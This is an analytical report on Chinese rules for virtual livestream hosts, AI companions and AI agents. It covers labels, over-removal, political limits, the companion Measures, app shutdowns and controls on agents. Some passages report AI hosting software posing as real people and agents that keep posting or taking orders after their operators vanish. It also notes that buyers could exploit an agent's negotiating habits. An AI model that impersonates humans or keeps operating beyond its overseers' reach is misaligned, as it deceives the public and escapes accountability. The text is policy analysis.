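Virtual hosts have remained cheap as the rules have multiplied. JD.com's merchants broadcast with them far more in 2026 than a year earlier. The consultancy 艾媒咨询's *2026-2027年中国虚拟数字人产业发展与消费行为洞察报告* found that most businesses using AI digital humans are small and micro firms. It valued the core market in 2025 at 48.06 billion yuan (about US$7 billion) and forecast 93.56 billion by 2030. The rules have clearly not priced small businesses out, though growth might have been faster with fewer rules.

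Critics can still object that small merchants bear the heaviest cost, because large brands already have lawyers and night staff. Labels cost almost nothing, but a night supervisor paid 30 yuan an hour would cost more than a virtual host earns. At JD's average of about 130 yuan in sales an hour and a 20 percent margin, the host earns its merchant about 26 yuan an hour. If one supervisor watched ten rooms, the cost would fall to 3 yuan an hour per room, so the objection is much weaker where merchants can share supervisors.

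The law professor 陈 proposes matching supervision to risk. Digital humans used for medical diagnosis or financial trading would need a licence and a full audit. For entertainment and basic customer service, officials would mostly offer guidance or check afterwards. A livestream selling snacks would fall in the lower-risk group, though viewers could still ask it a high-risk question, such as one about peanut allergy.

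### Do vague duties lead platforms to remove too much?

Platforms have to guess which measures officials will accept as "effective" against AI deception. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that Chinese regulation of technology companies swings between lax periods and sudden crackdowns. A platform that expects a crackdown has reason to delete doubtful videos early, since it risks a fine for leaving a fake online and usually loses little by removing an honest seller. The industry insider who spoke to 程 had the same worry about phrase filters.

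*识别AI仿冒平台需担起责任* (2026), a commentary on the Wu Yue case in the state newspaper 经济日报, argues that platforms can recognise and block the combination of a famous face, a sales link and exaggerated claims. A filter that blocked only content with all three would spare most honest creators. It would not help a platform decide whether an unknown virtual host's praise of a face cream describes an invented experience, so the risk of over-removal remains in such cases.

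Platforms could settle much of the argument by publishing how many sellers appealed under each rule and how many won. Those figures would still undercount mistakes, because some honest sellers will not bother to appeal.

### Labels that viewers ignore or misread

Viewers who see "AI生成" on every second video may stop noticing it. The draft rules on digital humans would make this worse by adding a "digital human" notice, possibly next to the platform's own warning and the word "advertisement". Most label experiments show people a few posts in one sitting, so they cannot detect whether people start to ignore labels over months. Researchers would have to test the same shoppers repeatedly, for example in their first and eighth weeks of seeing labels.

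If viewers stopped noticing the label, inspectors could still measure it, and deceived buyers could still use it as evidence of what the seller disclosed. But these uses help after a bad purchase, whereas Article 37 is meant to inform people before they buy. A single combined notice would do this better than three separate ones.

Some people may read too much into a label. CCTV found sellers who believed that marking a video "AI生成" freed them from liability for its content. Viewers might likewise take an official-looking notice as a sign that somebody had checked the product. The experiments in *Unspectacular Feed* also suggest that a false pitch by a human seller may look more honest because it has no AI label.

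The Changping and Fang Taozi cases dealt with the sellers but did not correct what viewers had been led to believe. According to research in *Unspectacular Feed*, labels that warn of harm discourage people from sharing misinformation more effectively than labels that only disclose AI origin. A platform could therefore keep the neutral AI label for every virtual host and add a specific warning when any host, human or virtual, says that an ordinary food treats a disease.

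### Political speech and satire

The hardest objection to answer is that the same rules also control political content outside shopping. Article 4 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers to keep to the "correct political direction", and Article 6 forbids using the technology to harm the national image. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes information control as a central goal of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. The ethicists Emmie Hine and Luciano Floridi raised the same concern about the draft deep synthesis rules in *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability, but at what cost?* (2022).

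A comedian could use the snack company's vendor to make a digital official who boasts absurdly about a failed building project. Even if the comedian labels the figure correctly and sells nothing, the video could still break Article 6. The draft rules on digital humans would also forbid mocking a person's likeness. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires only a light disclosure for deepfakes that are evidently satirical or artistic, so that the notice does not spoil the work.

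Defenders of the Chinese rules can point out that the sales provisions are separable. Article 37 of the Livestream Measures applies only to selling, not to opinions about the government, so another country could copy it without copying Article 6. This is a good argument for a foreign legislator, but it doesn't help the comedian, who has to deal with both sets of rules and the same regulator.

The CAC also combines the two kinds of control in its campaigns and reports one total for everything removed. If it published removals by legal ground and let outside researchers review a random sample, those researchers could estimate how many of the deleted items were fraud and how many were satire.

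## Applying the same approach to AI agents

Chinese regulators have extended much of the method they developed for virtual hosts to other AI systems that deal with the public. Some, such as companion apps, only talk, while others also carry out tasks like booking a taxi or buying goods. The Chinese word 智能体 (agent) covers both, so news that an app has closed its "agents" may be about chat characters rather than software that carries out tasks.

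### Rules for AI companions

The CAC and four other departments issued the Humanlike Interaction Measures on 10 April 2026. They apply to AI services that imitate a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide sustained emotional interaction to the public in China. The CAC's December 2025 draft covered any emotional interaction, so adding "sustained" narrowed the scope considerably. The Measures do not mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) considers them unlikely to cover services run from abroad.

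Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI and not a natural person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, providers must repeat this in a pop-up or another conspicuous way. They must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins lists the two-hour reminder among the duties towards dependent users, but in the full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, it is a separate sentence that applies to all users.

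Article 8 forbids providers from flattering users to the point that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Under Article 10, a service may not have the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction. When a user asks to leave, the provider must promptly end the conversation and may not prolong it to keep them there.

A provider must assess the service's safety and report to the CAC's provincial office before launch, after a major change caused by new technology, when the service reaches the user thresholds, or if there is a risk to national security or the public interest. The assessment covers training data, the handling of users in crisis, users' ages and hours of use, and complaints. The provider must also file its algorithm, and officials check the filing every year.

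| Element | Virtual livestream host | AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A notice throughout the broadcast | Notice that the user is talking to AI; extra reminders for dependence and long use |
| Responsible party | Room operator | Service provider |
| Gatekeeper | Livestream platform | App store, which checks assessments and filings before listing an app |
| Before launch | Vendor files its algorithm and assesses its face and voice tools | Provider files its algorithm and submits a safety assessment |
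| Records | Platform keeps replays and transaction records for three years | Provider keeps network logs as other laws require |

### When a sales host could count as a companion

Article 2 excludes customer service, question-and-answer tools, work assistants, education and research from the Measures, but only where they involve no sustained emotional interaction. A company therefore cannot avoid the Measures by calling an AI companion "customer service".

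The invented snack company's host probably falls outside the Measures while it speaks to all viewers through one public stream and answers questions about biscuits. Suppose the company then opens a members' chat, where the host talks privately with each regular customer. It remembers that one woman's mother is ill, asks how she slept and, some evenings, suggests a box of nuts. The Measures would very probably apply to that service because it imitates a personality and offers emotional support over many conversations.

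The provider would then have to collect each user's age and the contact details of a guardian or emergency contact. It would need customers' separate consent before training a model on sensitive information from their conversations. Under Article 13, it would also have to step in if it found that a user was suffering a major loss of property, which for a sales service could mean stopping a high-spending customer from buying. The Measures do not define a major loss, so it would be hard to say whether the rule covers, for example, a pensioner who spends half her income on snacks.

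The Measures are less clear about a host that stays in the public room but greets a nightly viewer by name and asks about her family, because they do not say how many days or conversations make an interaction "sustained". The company can avoid the question by not letting the model remember individual viewers, which would have little effect on biscuit sales.

Virtual hosts may also need an ethics review under separate rules of April 2026. 段 and colleagues think that large-scale virtual hosts could need a review by outside experts, because this requirement covers systems able to mobilise public opinion. A single host selling snacks is unlikely to need this review, but a vendor supplying thousands of hosts might. The expert review is unnecessary if the service has already gone through a filing or approval that makes ethics a condition.

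### Doubao and Qwen withdraw their users' agents

Before the Measures took effect on 15 July 2026, two of China's largest consumer AI apps closed the features that let users create their own agents. The agents were mostly named assistants, tutors, role-playing characters and companions with a fixed personality. ByteDance's Doubao told users on 3 July that its agent feature would close on 15 July, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Users could not view or recover their agent data after 15 October. Alibaba's Qwen announced a day later that it would disable humanlike and user-made agents on 10 July and its wider agent functions by 15 July. Its users lost their settings and past conversations.

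Doubao's stated reason was "product function adjustments". Stanciuc reports Qwen's timetable but gives no reason from the company. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its assistant Yuanbao in June.

Judging by the dates, the new rules are the most likely cause of the closure, though Doubao did not mention them. An app that lets anyone create a character cannot easily assess each one for safety, and it would have to make sure that none acted as a virtual partner to a minor. Closing the feature was the easiest way to comply, but it also removed tutors and assistants that the Measures were never meant to restrict. Users complained of a "one size fits all" response and suggested paid access and identity checks instead, according to a summary beside 祝嫣然's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (2026).

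The Measures may have encouraged this caution by leaving it unclear who is responsible for a user's creation. 董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the vague definitions and the unclear position of regulated parties. They propose different duties for direct and indirect providers, and a definition that adds examples to the general test. A clearer division might have let Doubao keep its users' language tutors while closing their virtual partners.

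### Agents in the 2026 campaign

The CAC also used its 2026 campaign against AI abuse to act on agents. One group of cases in the September notice concerned AI "hosting" software, which runs social media accounts in place of a person. Accounts on WeChat, Weibo and Douyin had directed users to this software, which posed as real people, commented on posts and produced large amounts of near-identical text. The CAC treated this as the work of an "internet water army", the Chinese term for paid crowds of fake commenters. The notice lists the accounts but not the companies that made the software.

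Another group concerned websites whose agents had obscene cover pictures, profiles or conversations, some of them harmful to minors. If operators refused to make corrections, officials could warn or fine them, or have the service removed or closed. The CAC held the sites responsible for agents on their service, much as room operators are responsible for their hosts under the Livestream Measures. The CAC did not publish separate totals for agents. *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (孙明源, 2026) reports that the whole campaign led to action against 2,337 accounts and 57 apps in Beijing.

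### Policy on agents that act

Chinese policy encourages AI agents that act, but also calls for controls on them. *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (周圆, 王浡 and 李力可, 2026) cites a survey in which the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3 percent at the end of 2024 to 40.3 percent in the first half of 2026. It also describes a phone assistant that books a ride home when the owner asks. The assistant works out the time and destination, calls a taxi service, and chooses the car and route without the owner opening an app.

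On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on agents. The guidelines define an agent as an intelligent system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). They list 19 uses to promote, in fields from scientific research to consumer spending. In Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a CAC official said that agents' autonomy and extensive permissions risk privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The guidelines therefore support tools to detect, interrupt and reverse improper behaviour by agents, and mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare and transport.

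Guidelines of this kind set policy and cannot create fines. More detailed documents have followed:

- In June the authorities published seven national standards on how agents connect with each other, including standards on identity codes and the use of tools. Their code, GB/Z, marks them as technical guidance, which binds companies even less than a recommended standard.
- In October Beijing announced ten measures that include exploring different levels of supervision for different classes of agent.
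- On 6 November the industry ministry announced closer control of network access for devices with agents, in 中国网's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). Phones already need the ministry's permit to connect to public networks.
- The same month, 20 organisations including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Douyin launched a voluntary code on agents, according to 科技日报's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026).

### Duties that carry over

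Disclosure works well when an agent talks to its own user, because a voice assistant can introduce itself as AI and an app can keep a notice on screen. It works less well when the agent contacts somebody else. If a customer's agent phones the snack company to ask about an order, the employee who answers is not a "user" of the agent, so the Humanlike Interaction Measures would not protect her even if they covered the service. Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions might protect her if the synthetic voice could confuse the public.

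Foreign laws also come closest to China's on disclosure. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This rule would protect the employee on the telephone. Companies must also disclose deepfakes, and output from AI generators must carry machine-readable marks, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to allow more time for generators already on the market. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers only companion chatbots and, like the Chinese Measures, leaves out customer service. Operators must disclose the AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, follow a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and remind known minors at least every three hours. Injured users can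 sue under the Californian law, whereas the Chinese Measures leave enforcement to officials. China requires more before launch, since neither Article 50 nor SB 243 requires a provider to file an algorithm.

The approach of naming a responsible operator also works well when a company uses an agent for its own business. The company chooses the task, grants access to its accounts and can switch the agent off, much as a livestream room operator can with a virtual host. A private person who asks her phone to book a taxi has much less control. It is reasonable to hold her to the booking she asked for, but she cannot inspect or correct the model, so the company that supplies the assistant should be responsible for defects.

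App stores and phone makers can act as gatekeepers for agents that reach the public through them. Some of these agents are already being filed with the authorities before launch. 孙明源 reports that the phone assistants from Xiaomi, Samsung and Doubao have completed filing in Beijing, where the authorities have filed a total of 259 large models and registered 195 AI products.

Records matter more for agents than for hosts, because an agent may act when nobody is watching. A useful record of a purchase would include the user's instruction and limits, the information the agent received and each tool it used. For the taxi booking, the phone maker, the assistant's provider and the taxi service may each hold part of the record. No national standard yet covers how to audit an agent. In July an official at the institute that helps write the standards described auditing and transactions as gaps still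 to fill (周圆, 2026, *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*).

### Agents that buy or negotiate

Suppose a customer tells her phone assistant to buy two bags of biscuits for less than 35 yuan, and the assistant negotiates with the software behind the snack company's host. The label on the livestream does not help her because she is not watching, and the live signal may not carry a hidden label that her assistant could read.

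Even a perfect AI label would not tell the snack company whom the assistant represents, how much it may spend or whether the customer must confirm the order. An identity code can help show whom the assistant represents, but it does not by itself set a spending limit. Article 6 of the Humanlike Interaction Measures supports research into electronic signatures for authorisation. These could fill the gap if the customer signed a spending limit that the seller's software could check.

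Mistakes are already difficult to correct after a virtual host makes them, and they are harder to correct when an agent spends money, because its deals normally bind whoever uses it. A limit on each transaction is not enough. If the snack company's purchasing agent may spend 5,000 yuan per order on peanuts, and a faulty stock figure leads it to place 40 orders of that size in a day, it commits the company to 200,000 yuan without breaking the limit. The company also needs a daily limit and a person who approves anything unusual before the agent pays.

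Labels also don't stop buyers from exploiting an agent's negotiating habits. A buyer who discovers that an agent always gives way after the third refusal can use the trick repeatedly, and against every seller that uses the same model. A human salesperson would probably notice the pattern. Sellers can protect themselves by fixing the lowest price outside the model, so that buyers can't argue it down.

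### Agents without a platform

A sales host needs a platform to reach viewers, so the platform has power over it. Some agents don't depend on a platform in this way. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became a craze in China in early 2026, can run on a person's own computer. Users can install it without an app store and connect it to email, websites and messaging services.

The companies such an agent depends on can still do part of the job. A model provider can refuse harmful requests, and WeChat and Xiaohongshu already act against automated accounts. A payment company can stop suspicious transfers, although it sees the amount and the recipient but not the promises that led to the sale. None of these companies sees the whole task, and if the user runs a downloadable model on her own machine, the model provider sees none of it.

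The industry ministry's plan for devices would not close this gap either, since an agent can run on an ordinary computer or a rented server. The voluntary code binds only those who join it. For such agents, the rules on what people may do, such as fraud and consumer protection laws, matter more than any check before launch.

### Agents that change after filing

Officials assess or file an AI service as it is at a single point in time. A virtual host changes when its vendor installs an update, but an agent can also change by storing memories, gaining access to new tools or learning from use. Beijing's policy encourages learning from use. 孙明源 quotes a planning official who wants to support models that learn online and evolve on their own.

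An agent that learned every night could go through 14 versions before the ten-working-day deadline for reporting the first change. The Humanlike Interaction Measures require a new assessment when new technology causes a "major" change in a service, but they do not define "major". They also do not cover an agent that only does business.

An agent can become more dangerous without any change to its model. If the snack company gave its customer service agent permission to issue refunds, the filed algorithm would stay the same, but a customer who tricked the agent could now take money. Regulators could therefore require companies to file both the algorithm and the agent's limits, such as the tools it can use, the amount it can spend and the decisions it must leave to a person. Companies would report any change to these limits before making it. To track changes to the model itself, they could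 ask every new version the same test questions and keep the results. These tests would miss faults that the questions did not cover, but inspectors could compare the results over time.

### Operators who cannot be found

The duties placed on an operator can be enforced only if the operator can be found. Sellers already evade the livestream rules by abandoning one account and opening another, and an agent makes evasion easier because it can keep working after its operator has left. If someone pays in advance for a server and a model, the agent can go on posting or taking orders until the money runs out.

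A draft revision of the *互联网信息服务管理办法* (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026), the general rules on internet services, would tighten identity checks. The CAC took comments on it until 2 August. Internet access companies could not serve an unapproved information service. Providers would have to verify users through the national online identity service, an identity number or a business registration code. The draft would also forbid people from using somebody else's identity or account, or from helping others evade the checks.

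Platforms would have to recheck existing accounts and act against those that do not match their user's real identity or have gone unused for more than six months. An account run by an agent would never look unused, even if its operator had disappeared long ago. The identity check would also miss an account opened with a relative's real details, like Yuan's.

A better test for agents would be whether a person is still in charge. Platforms and payment companies could require the verified operator to renew an agent's permission every 30 days, perhaps with a face check, and suspend the agent otherwise. An abandoned agent could then use those services for a month at most. Renewal would be a small nuisance for honest users. Criminals could still pay someone to renew for them, but they would need that person's cooperation every month, and investigators would have somebody to question. The method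 would not work on an agent that runs on a foreign server and takes payment through foreign services.
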